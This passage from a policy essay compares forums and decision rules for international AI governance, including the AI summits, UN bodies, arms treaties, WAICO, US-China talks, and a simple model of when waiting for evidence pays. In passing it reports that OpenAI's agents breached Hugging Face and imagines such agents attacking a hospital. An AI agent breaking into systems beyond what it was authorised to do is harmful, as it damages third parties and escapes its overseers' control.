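A summit host can drop a subject by leaving it out, as happened with the thresholds for severe risk. In Seoul, ministers agreed to develop proposals on when a model's risks would count as severe, in time for the next summit. France, the next host, called its event the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to jobs, investment, energy use and AI in the public interest. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and nobody had to object to them or explain why they were missing. In talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, a delegation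 that wants to remove a phrase from a draft has to argue for the removal in front of the others.

The British government complained that the Paris summit's text did too little on national security, and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. India then organised its summit around people, planet and progress, with safe and trusted AI as one of seven working themes.

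The number of signatures rose as the warnings faded, probably partly because more governments will sign a weaker text. But the United States also changed its government between Seoul and Paris, and France and India had their own priorities. Four summits are too few to separate these causes.

Some of what the early summits started has lasted better than the declarations. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that set limits on acceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it within those limits. Most of the leading developers published frameworks, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to do so. Lawmakers had existing frameworks to build on, though they might have thought of the requirement without the summit.

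Hosts also exercise control outside the AI summits. When France hosted the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, at Évian in June 2026, it seated AI executives with the leaders for a working lunch. Tanner and colleagues report that the leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of the leaders' texts mentioned the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, which officials had updated only a month earlier.

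### The International AI Safety Report

The scientific reports prepared for the summits continued to cover catastrophic risk after the summit declarations dropped it. At Bletchley Park, governments commissioned a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions came out before those in Paris and New Delhi. About a hundred experts contributed to each full edition, with advice from a panel nominated by some 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

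The International AI Safety Report covers the subjects that the later declarations dropped, such as AI help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It does not recommend policies, and no government has to act on its findings or reply to them. A host can therefore welcome the report and hold a summit on something else, as France and India did.

As with the UN panel's reports, this separation also keeps governments from bargaining over the warnings. But the report depends on the goodwill of a few governments, especially Britain, which provides its secretariat. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, according to Time magazine, but the report was still published.

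The report's effect on governments is hard to measure. Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought this report and the UN panel's were helping different forums converge on the same risks, such as biosecurity, labour market disruption and threats to individual autonomy. So the evidence may be influencing which subjects officials regard as normal, even though it has not kept those subjects in the summit texts. Some of the agreement could also be because the same experts worked on both reports.

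### The Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, every decision needs nine votes, and a permanent member can veto any non-procedural decision by voting against it. Adding a subject to the agenda is procedural, so nine of the ten elected members could in theory open a discussion against the wishes of all five permanent members.

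Members use this rule when a subject is controversial. In January 2022 Russia tried to prevent a meeting on its military build-up around Ukraine, but ten members voted to hold it and only Russia and China voted against. In December 2018 the United States dropped a planned meeting on human rights in North Korea because it could not find nine supporters. A permanent member can also argue that a question is not procedural and try to veto its classification as procedural. States have hardly used this tactic, called the double veto, since the 1950s.

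AI has mostly reached the Council through its presidency, which is an easier route. The presidency passes to a different member every month, and the president can usually arrange a meeting on a theme of its choice. Britain held the first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, with the researcher Yi Zeng and Jack Clark of Anthropic among the briefers. The United States held another in December 2024, and South Korea held a third in September 2025.

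At the 2023 meeting, Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI. Its delegate said that experts needed to discuss the subject first, perhaps for several years, and that specialised bodies were already doing so. He was in effect asking for prior study, which the Council does not require. The meeting went ahead despite the objection.

On 23 September 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, briefed the Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Two days earlier, the UN's AI panel had published its brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Few forums are more prominent for discussing the risks of advanced AI, and unlike the UN Dialogue, the Council can discuss military uses. But company heads cannot vote or propose a resolution there, and a briefing creates no obligations. The Council's meetings from 2023 to 2025 had not led to a resolution on AI either.

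In principle, the Council could do more than any other forum, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member without ratification. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to prohibit terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require every government to secure its most capable AI models against theft, and it would take effect far sooner than a treaty.

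It would also need the consent of the countries whose developers it would bind. At the 2025 debate, the American representative rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. President Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. While that remains American policy, a general limit on advanced AI has almost no chance of passing. A narrow measure against terrorists might still pass, because it would not restrain the permanent members' armed forces and might not restrain their companies.

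### Treaties negotiated outside the weapons convention

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often mention landmines and cluster munitions, because governments banned both after talks in the CCW had stalled or produced too little.

In May 1996 the convention's parties agreed by consensus to tighter rules on mines but not to a ban. That October, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted to go further. On its last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised most of them with an invitation to return by the end of 1997 and sign a treaty. Austria wrote the draft. Negotiators finished it in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 governments signed that December.

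The United States joined the Oslo talks and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and a nine-year delay before parts of the ban applied. The other governments refused, and it withdrew. In the CCW, it could have blocked agreement until it got both.

The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same pattern ten years later. The CCW's review conference ended in November 2006 without a mandate to negotiate on them, and Norway announced separate talks the same day. In May 2008, in Dublin, 107 governments adopted a treaty. Getting from the failed conference to an agreed text took eighteen months, which is very quick compared with the talks on autonomous weapons.

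The organisers of both treaties replaced consensus with a different gate. A government had to endorse the aim of a ban before it could take a full part in the final negotiations, while others could only observe. This kept determined opponents from weakening the text, but it also left the governments that had the most to give up with little influence over the text and little reason to join.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 sets conditions for exporting conventional weapons. Governments negotiated it at the UN under a consensus rule, largely because the United States had insisted on one. The first conference, in July 2012, ended without agreement after the United States and then Russia asked for more time. At the second, in March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to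 3, with 23 abstentions.

| Treaty | Parties in 2026 | Major military powers outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Landmines (1997) | About 160 | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, North and South Korea |
| Cluster munitions (2008) | About 110 | The same countries, and Turkey |
| Arms trade (2013) | About 115 | United States (signed but did not ratify), Russia, India, Pakistan |

China abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 but joined in 2020. This somewhat supports the UN route, since a government that took part in the negotiations may find it easier to join later. But the treaty's supporters had already made concessions to reach consensus, such as weaker rules on ammunition, and could not easily withdraw them when consensus failed.

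### Effects on governments that did not join

Supporters of banning a weapon by treaty without the major powers expect the ban to make the weapon so disreputable that even countries outside the treaty avoid it. The landmine treaty is the best test of this because it is the oldest such treaty.

Since the Gulf War of 1991, the only known US use of anti-personnel mines has been a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. Legal trade in the mines has practically stopped, including among countries outside the treaty. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty has influenced governments that never joined.

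Not all of this is due to the treaty. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before governments agreed on the ban, and a country that fights mostly abroad has less use for mines than one with a hostile neighbour. Recorded casualties, which passed 6,000 again in 2024, also depend on which wars are under way and how complete the counts are.

Russia's war in Ukraine has shown how quickly the restraint can fail. Russian forces have laid mines there on a huge scale, and in 2024 the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which was a party to the treaty. Non-members can also influence members. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the treaty in late 2025 and early 2026, citing the threat from Russia.

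The evidence on cluster munitions is also mixed. A few weeks after the 2008 Dublin conference, the US Defense Department promised to stop using the least reliable types by 2018, and the last American manufacturer ended production in 2016. But the department dropped the deadline in 2017, and the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. It is hard to show that the Arms Trade Treaty has had much effect even on its members, since Britain and France kept selling weapons to Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen.

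Leaving the CCW had another drawback. In 2011 the United States and other countries with large stockpiles supported a weaker protocol within the convention that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 governments, most of them committed to the full ban, objected that it would legitimise newer ones, and the proposal failed. They may have been right to protect the stronger rule, but as a result the countries with most of the world's cluster munitions accepted no new limit.

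For autonomous weapons, the General Assembly vote of October 2026 suggests that a majority could open talks elsewhere. The arms trade example is an imperfect parallel, because governments took a finished treaty to the Assembly in 2013, while the experts on autonomous weapons have so far produced only elements of a possible agreement. A separate treaty could probably restrain some buyers and exporters of these weapons. Its effect on Russia or the United States would depend on whether their armed forces decided they could do without them, as American commanders more or less did with landmines.

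### A treaty that starts with the major powers

The landmine method would work poorly for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a treaty without them would cover little of the activity it was meant to control.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that works on catastrophic risks from AI, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would halt the development of AI that is much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. The two countries would form an executive council, add other powerful states where necessary and press the rest of the world to join, with sanctions if persuasion failed.

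The treaty would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps:

- below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need approval and monitoring
- above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be illegal

Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. They want a wide safety margin because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more capability out of the same amount. To enforce the limits, governments would track AI chips and move any large group of them to monitored sites. They would also restrict some research, since new algorithms could make the limits useless.

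Scher and colleagues argue that no country can halt AI development alone. If only the United States stopped, they estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Two governments can also change a limit faster than a conference of 190 could, which matters when the technology is changing quickly.

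This design would avoid the problem Singapore raised about a treaty on autonomous weapons, that states with significant capabilities might not join. But most countries would be bound by rules made by a council on which they had no seat. Each of the two founders would presumably have to agree to anything important, so the proposal depends entirely on the relationship between them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they offer the text so that it is ready if that changes.

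### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has chosen to build a new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Ten signatories were African, twelve were Asian, and the rest included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

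Membership has grown since then. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Qianlong (2026), a Beijing news site citing state television. By 12 August China's foreign minister was giving the number of founding states as 38, and his ministry gave the same number in November, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. No member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

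The Russian foreign ministry published the WAICO agreement, including its voting rules, and the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through its articles. All members sit on a council, which needs two thirds of them present to make decisions. They try to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. No member, including China, has a veto. With 38 members, the council would need 26 present, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision.

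An operative article of the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, whereas the UN Dialogue's limit is in a preamble. The limit may keep military AI out of WAICO's decisions, but it did not stop an Iranian official from raising the subject at the organisation's first meeting, in Beijing. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that he blamed American and Israeli use of military AI for the deaths of schoolchildren in Iran and called for action against the militarisation of AI.

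Equal votes do not give members equal influence. Anna Sytnik (2026), in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a column for the Russian newspaper Kommersant, points out that WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and no permanent independent source of scientific advice. The agreement allows companies and individuals as well as governments to contribute money. It does not limit how much a single donor can give or require a public register of contributions. If China pays for most of the staff and projects, its officials could shape what reaches the council without needing to win a vote.

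It is also unclear how much rule-making WAICO will do. Magliveras thinks it could adopt binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. Its listed functions, which are more modest, are to coordinate members' strategies, rules and technical standards, build skills, and match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* argues that the organisation can shape how people use AI without formal authority. That seems more likely than formal rule-making. Sytnik reports that China has promised 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. Officials who learn on Chinese systems may well adopt the standards that come with them.

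WAICO offers many of these governments something the UN cannot, because the General Assembly can pass a resolution on the AI divide but has no chips or cloud computing to distribute. However, countries may have to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica, a rival grouping led by the United States that aims to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Kazakhstan belongs to both. According to Sytnik, American officials have drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese organisation could lose their place in the American one, although this is not yet a formal rule.

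WAICO may not legally exist yet, because its agreement enters into force only after three ratifications. China ratified first, and Vesti, a Russian state news service, reported on 18 November that the Russian government had also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru, a Russian site for accountants, gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. A third ratification would start the organisation with three members, and any two of them could hold a valid meeting and take decisions.

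Before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. He is unlikely to have expected the United States to accept, given its hostility to global regulation of AI.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments had by then agreed on a much smaller forum. After Xi Jinping, China's president, visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com,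 quotes both announcements, which otherwise match closely.

In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The incident channel may be the most useful part, because the two governments could use it without agreeing on how to regulate AI. If agents like those that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese hospital, a prompt American warning could stop Chinese officials from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one.

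No other country can block this dialogue, and its scope does not exclude military AI. But either government can end it by not turning up. The United States and China held an earlier round of official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second before President Joe Biden left office.

Both announcements promised another exchange in or by November 2026. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent, before leaving for China that month, said the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reported his remark but noted that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Its report did not mention a separate session of the dialogue.

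In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. The new understanding would apply to any military decision, not only nuclear use, but it is much weaker evidence of a commitment. Without a text, nobody can say whether "involved" means that an officer must approve each target or only that someone must switch the system on. China has not had to confirm or deny Bessent's account, and the next American official to raise the subject will have no agreed wording to hold China to.

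## Do gates prevent premature rules or block needed ones?

The dialogue between the United States and China needed the consent of two governments, while chrysotile asbestos can be listed under the Rotterdam Convention only if none of 167 governments objects. The table's fourth column shows the number of years from a first formal proposal, or a request for a study, to a decision to start writing rules.

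| Case | Gate | Who can close it | Years to a decision to write rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | Consensus | Any of 128 parties | 8 (2018 to 2026), if "elaborate an instrument" counts | Mandate for an instrument of undecided legal form |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Scope limit; no power to make rules | General Assembly, by majority if necessary | No decision | Reports and discussion on civilian AI |
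| UNESCO recommendation | Prior study | A majority of members | About 1 | Non-binding text, 2021 |
| Council of Europe convention | Prior study | Committee of Ministers | About 2 | Treaty adopted in 2024, not in force |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Ballot on new work | A little over a third of those voting, or members that send no experts | Under 1 | Voluntary standard, 2023 |
| Severe-risk thresholds at AI summits | Selection by host | The next host | No decision | Absent from the Paris text, 2025 |
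| Landmines, outside the CCW | Endorsement of a ban before full participation | The organisers | Under 1 | Treaty without several major military powers, 1997 |
| Chrysotile asbestos | Consensus | Any of 167 parties | No decision after 21 | Not listed |
| Synthetic biology | Criteria for new issues | The parties, normally by consensus | No decision after 16 | Expert groups and non-binding conditions for gene drives |
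| Ozone | None before the treaty; expert reviews after it | No single government, for tighter limits | 11 | CFCs almost eliminated |
| Autonomous ships | Prior study | The IMO's safety committee | About 3 | Voluntary code, 2026 |

For chrysotile, the count starts with the experts' recommendation in 2005, and the decision to list it has not been made. For ozone, nobody made a formal proposal in 1974, so the count starts with the first scientific warning, issued that year, and ends with the framework treaty of 1985.

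The waits are mostly longest where one government can object. Consensus may not be the reason, because governments tend to insist on it for the subjects they care about most, and those might have taken years under any rule. UNESCO's members, by contrast, voted on a non-binding text about ethics. Even if the parties to the CCW could vote, Russia would still be a military power with reasons to refuse a treaty.

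The table also leaves out every issue that nobody proposed. A diplomat who knows that a subject has no chance will probably spend the year on something else, which leaves no record. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a gate, either. This biases the record against gates, because doctors can count the patients harmed when a rule on asbestos is blocked, but nobody has reason to investigate a bad rule that never took effect and so had no victims. None of these cases contains a clear example of a harmful rule that a gate stopped, but this is weaker evidence against gates than it may seem, since such an example would be very hard to find.

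### Decision rules and output

Larger samples help a little to separate the effect of a rule from that of its subject matter. Gould (2016) coded the decision-making rules of 219 international organisations and found that consensus had spread widely and abruptly. She argues that this makes organisations more opaque. The Rotterdam Convention's proposed second list illustrates why, since nobody knew that 40 governments would oppose it until they voted.

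Only 35% of 266 international organisations required unanimity or consensus in 2004, while 44% used majority voting and 18% weighted members' votes. Practice can also differ from the formal rules. The World Trade Organization's rules allow it to decide most matters by simple majority, but it hardly ever does.

A comparison of 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011, covering tens of thousands of decisions, tests more directly whether voting rules matter. It compares each organisation with its own past, because some bodies take a dozen decisions a year and the EU takes hundreds. Organisations that moved towards majority voting increased their output in the long run. On a scale of majority voting from 0 to 1, a move from 0.12 to 0.37 was associated with a rise of 0.14 in an index of yearly output relative to the organisation's earlier average. When the Lisbon Treaty extended majority voting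 in the EU in 2009, the statistical model predicted a rise of 0.05 in this index. The actual rise from 2010 to 2011 was 0.04, or about 120 more decisions.

In the same data, giving campaigners, companies and scientists more access was associated with higher output in organisations that relied heavily on majority voting (a rise of 0.24 in the index) but lower output where every state had a veto (a fall of 0.17). A plausible reason is that outsiders bring proposals and information, which any single government can reject under consensus. So even if the EU and the campaigners win observers more speaking time at the CCW in Geneva, this may do little to produce a decision.

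The index measures the quantity of output but not its quality, so an organisation could raise its score by adopting more useless resolutions. The effect of majority voting is also not statistically significant in some versions of the model. In organisations that worked mainly by consensus, a shift towards voting was associated with lower output in the short run, perhaps because members needed time to adjust.

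Sommerer and Tallberg's earlier paper, *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, studied 20 organisations from 1980 to 2015 and found that voting rules alone had ambiguous effects. Conflicting preferences did more damage under unanimity, while a large membership was more of a problem under majority voting. States in the autonomous weapons talks have unusually conflicting preferences, and any one of them can stop the talks. The finding about unanimity is therefore a bad sign for these talks, even if majority voting is not a general solution.

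Whether an organisation responds to the right things matters more than how much it produces. *Optimal decision rules in multilateral aid funds* finds that funds that decide by majority respond more than those that use consensus when a recipient country changes, for instance by improving its bureaucracy. The paper's model also supports keeping unanimity in some funds, because a majority can direct the money to its own members and leave the others with little. Rules on AI could have a similar problem if most governments agreed on restrictions that burdened only a few.

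*When are international organizations responsive to policy problems?* (2023) offers some support to defenders of the present system. It found that organisations do respond to security problems, and that the severity of a problem explained the response better than differences in power between states. The same was true of the UN Security Council, where five states hold vetoes. But officials can usually see how severe a war is, whereas the argument about advanced AI is largely about harm that has not happened yet.

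### The case for strict gates

The best reason to be careful about adopting international rules is that they are hard to change later. A national parliament can amend a bad definition the next year, but a treaty amendment often needs new ratifications, and in a consensus body any government that prefers the existing text can block a correction. For example, the collision rule that requires a lookout "by sight and hearing" made sense when every ship had a crew, but it is harder to apply to ships without one.

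Definitions of AI, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, could become outdated much sooner. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers could keep improving their models within such a limit. A limit that seemed strict when signed could be lax five years later, or far too strict if researchers found good ways to make large models safe.

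The best reply is that governments can write rules they expect to correct. The first ozone limits were too weak, but the parties had made them easy to tighten and replaced them within three years. Delay does not guarantee a good definition. After twelve years of expert meetings on autonomous weapons, France and Cuba disagreed within a week about what they had adopted. Still, nobody has shown that adjustable rules like the ozone limits would work for a technology whose dangerous versions are so hard to define.

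Another argument concerns the interests of the most powerful states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz contrasts the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946 to put nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international authority. Moscow rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. On the account Hatz reports, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

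This fits Singapore's warning about a treaty on autonomous weapons that the capable states do not join. A rule that cannot work without a certain government needs that government's consent to be useful. A consensus gate forces the other states to find out what that government would accept before they spend years on a text.

But the nuclear example also shows the risk of waiting for consent. Twenty-two years passed between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and by then five countries had tested nuclear weapons and the two superpowers had built tens of thousands of them. The Baruch Plan might have failed under any procedure, so this doesn't prove that a gate was responsible. Still, by the time powerful states agree to a rule, they may already have built what it was supposed to prevent.

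Powerful states may also object to particular features of a treaty rather than to being bound at all. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2017) found that specific obligations reduce the number of countries that join a treaty, but that monitoring and enforcement do not. Practical assistance increases participation substantially, and procedures for settling disputes tend to help too. Spilker and Koubi, who also worked on that research, studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000 and found that "hard" treaties deter ratification. Their description of hardness includes procedures for settling disputes, so researchers have not settled how much a treaty must give up to attract members. Environmental treaties also rarely affect the military balance, so both results are an uncertain guide to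 how Russia or the United States would respond.

The last argument for strict gates is that they give governments less reason to interfere with scientific panels. If a panel's finding automatically opened negotiations, governments that wanted to avoid them would fight over who sat on the panel and what it was allowed to find, as some have begun to do in the Rotterdam Convention's expert committee.

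*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025), named for a large AI research conference, makes a related case for building scientific agreement before policy. The paper describes how the climate panel, the IPCC, protects its credibility. IPCC authors seek agreement through discussion instead of voting, use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood, and can state alternative interpretations when they fail to agree. The UN's AI panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, co-chair Maria Ressa said, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

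Experts can keep this protection without letting governments ignore them. A mandate could require governments to answer a panel's report by a fixed date and give reasons, while leaving them free to reject its findings. That would put some pressure on the panel, but most of it would be on the people who have to decide. The experts on chrysotile won the scientific argument 20 years ago, but their credibility doesn't protect anyone if it is never used.

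### The case against strict gates

A single government can stop all the others, even without a good reason. The governments that blocked the listing of chrysotile suffered almost none of the harm from leaving importing countries without a warning, so they had little reason to consider it.

Defenders of the veto can answer that it also protects weaker states. A country with no army and little money can still block a decision in a consensus body, while under majority voting a rich country might buy the votes it needs. *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, published in The Loop, found that vetoes and exit clauses are more common in organisations whose members differ more in power. This suggests that weaker states demand such protection before they join.

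That is a good reason to give members some protection, but not necessarily a veto at every step. The Loop also reports that vetoes and exit clauses partly substitute for each other. About 41% of organisations that decide unanimously have an exit clause, compared with 57% of those that decide by majority with one vote per state. A country that can leave is less exposed to a bad majority decision. A government that can refuse to join a treaty does not also need the power to stop others from writing one.

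Demands for evidence are harder to judge because an honest government and a stalling one can make the same demand. AI developers hold much of the evidence and would bear much of the cost of regulation. Bommasani, who favours evidence first, accepts that the industry has an interest in the outcome. He also notes that researchers submitted more than 25,000 papers to NeurIPS in 2025, while basic facts, such as what people use the largest models for, remained obscure. More research in general will therefore not necessarily answer a regulator's question.

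He responds to the charge of delay by arguing that governments and scientists should produce evidence and agreement much faster, rather than regulate without them. The Council of Europe and IMO studies suggest that a study with a defined question is worth waiting for. The IPCC has completed six full assessments in 37 years, which makes it a less promising model for speed.

One fair test would be to ask a government, before the study begins, which result would change its position. If it can name one, its request for the study is probably sincere. No laboratory result would have changed the position of the governments that blocked chrysotile for economic reasons.

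The final objection is that AI can change faster than a mandate. Negotiators agree on what experts may examine, the experts spend two or three years on it, and by then companies have released several generations of models. Political conditions also change. Hatz describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to consider proposals they would normally have dismissed as naive. Such periods are short, and a gate that adds three years may cause governments to miss one even if everyone behind the gate is working hard.

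General rules and standing mandates partly make up for gates that block needed rules. The Council of Europe's treaty does not become obsolete when a new model appears, and the UN panel can study a new incident without asking permission. But a duty to "manage risks" doesn't specify which risks justify holding a model back, and technical change matters most for that detail.

### When waiting for proof pays

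Whether a government should wait for better evidence depends on numbers it usually doesn't have, but an invented example can show which ones matter. Suppose a danger has a 0.2 probability of being real. A rule against it does 10 units of harm if the danger turns out not to exist. Each year without a rule causes 4 units of harm if the danger is real. Governments can regulate now or wait for a study that will settle the question.

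- Regulating now has an expected cost of 0.8 × 10 = 8, since there is an 80% chance that the rule is a mistake.
- Waiting T years has an expected cost of 0.2 × 4 × T = 0.8T, since there is a 20% chance that the danger does harm in the meantime.

The two costs are equal when 0.8T = 8, so waiting pays if the study takes less than 10 years.

António Guterres has said that with AI "the cost of waiting is rising", as The Straits Times reported in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. If the harm from a real danger is 4 units in the first year and doubles each year, the total over T years is 4 × (2ᵀ − 1), which is 4 after one year, 12 after two and 28 after three. Waiting is then the better choice if 0.2 × 4 × (2ᵀ − 1) is less than 8, which requires 2ᵀ to be below 11 and T to be below about 3.5 years.

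Changing the probability gives a less obvious result.

| Probability that the danger is real | Longest study worth waiting for, steady harm | Longest study worth waiting for, harm doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 47.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.2 | 10 years | 3.5 years |
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 1.8 years |

If harm is steady, a sceptic who thinks the danger has a 5% chance of being real should accept a wait 19 times as long as someone who puts the chance at 50%. If harm doubles every year, the sceptic should accept a wait only about three times as long. People who disagree strongly about whether a danger exists may therefore be able to agree roughly on a deadline, provided they agree on how fast the harm would grow.

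The example makes several simplifying assumptions. The study is free and always correct, and governments act on it the same day. If the danger is real, the rule removes all the harm and has no drawbacks. A mistaken rule is never repealed or improved. Harm adds up over time but never reaches a point after which recovery is impossible. This last assumption leaves out what worries people most about losing control of advanced AI, and dropping it would shorten the acceptable wait.

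Assuming that governments act at once also makes waiting look better. For chrysotile, the relevant T includes the 20 years of politics that followed the science. A country that supports "study first" in a consensus body should add time for political delay to its estimate.

The possibility of repeal also strengthens the case for regulating early. Suppose a mistaken rule causes a loss of 1 unit a year and governments repeal it when the study is finished. Regulating now and waiting then have the same expected loss of 0.8 units a year, however long the study takes. If the harm grows at all, regulating first is better. But repeal has to be realistic, and a body that needs consensus to adopt a rule will usually need consensus to remove it. A strict gate therefore increases the loss from a mistaken rule, and its defenders can cite that as a reason to keep the gate strict.

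The closest thing to a growth rate for actual AI systems in the UN's evidence is a measure of capability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites one study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubling every four to seven months. If that trend continued through the CCW's new two-year mandate, leading systems that could complete one-hour tasks at the start could complete tasks of about 11 hours by the end at the slower rate, or 64 hours at the faster rate.

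The danger would not necessarily grow 11- or 64-fold. The study measured software tasks, and an agent that can write code for 64 hours may still be poor at aiming a weapon or culturing a virus. Harm also depends on who has access, how well the safeguards work and what defenders can do with the same systems. A model might need only a small improvement to become able to break into a well-protected network, after which more capability would add little. But the figures are a good reason to doubt that a study from the start of a mandate will still describe the systems in use at the end.

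### Other ways to build a gate

A body can make it easier to discuss an issue than to adopt rules on it. The Security Council does this by letting nine members put a subject on the agenda while keeping the veto for decisions. The parties to the biodiversity convention did much the same by accident when they kept working on synthetic biology without deciding whether it met their criteria. At the CCW, by contrast, Russia could block the agenda with the same objection it could have used against a treaty. If a majority could adopt agendas there, the November 2026 conference might have started work on Monday morning, and every government would still have had its veto over a new protocol.

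Governments that oppose low gates for discussion worry that talks lead to rules. Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty, which should reassure these governments and worry those that want rules. Opponents of rules can cite ongoing talks as evidence that something is being done, so a forum that makes it easy to start discussing a topic also needs a way to move it out of the discussion stage.

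A study with a deadline and a default next step would provide one. The mandates on autonomous weapons had deadlines, but when each one expired, states needed consensus on what to do next, and the easiest thing to agree on was usually another mandate. With a default, negotiations on the experts' text would begin on a set date unless states agreed otherwise. The UN's panel and Dialogue have only the deadline. The panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue of May 2027, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, but governments have no default next step after receiving it.

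Some international bodies already use defaults of this kind. An IMO safety amendment enters into force unless enough governments object. Since 1995 the World Trade Organization has adopted rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States could not block individual rulings, so it blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which still required consensus. By the end of 2019 the appeals body could no longer hear cases. Under a default, a determined government can still obstruct any step that requires consensus. For autonomous weapons, that step would probably be adopting the mandate that contains the default, which Russia would have had strong reason to refuse. Defaults are easier to obtain when states create a body, before they know which issues they will want to stop.

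Finke studied when governments should relax a limit on AI and found a similar trade-off. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race ahead. An expert council could judge the risk better, but governments may disagree with it and resent losing control. He recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start specifies when development can safely continue. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Including a date and a method for loosening a rule could make strict gates less necessary, because governments would have less to fear from adopting the rule too early.

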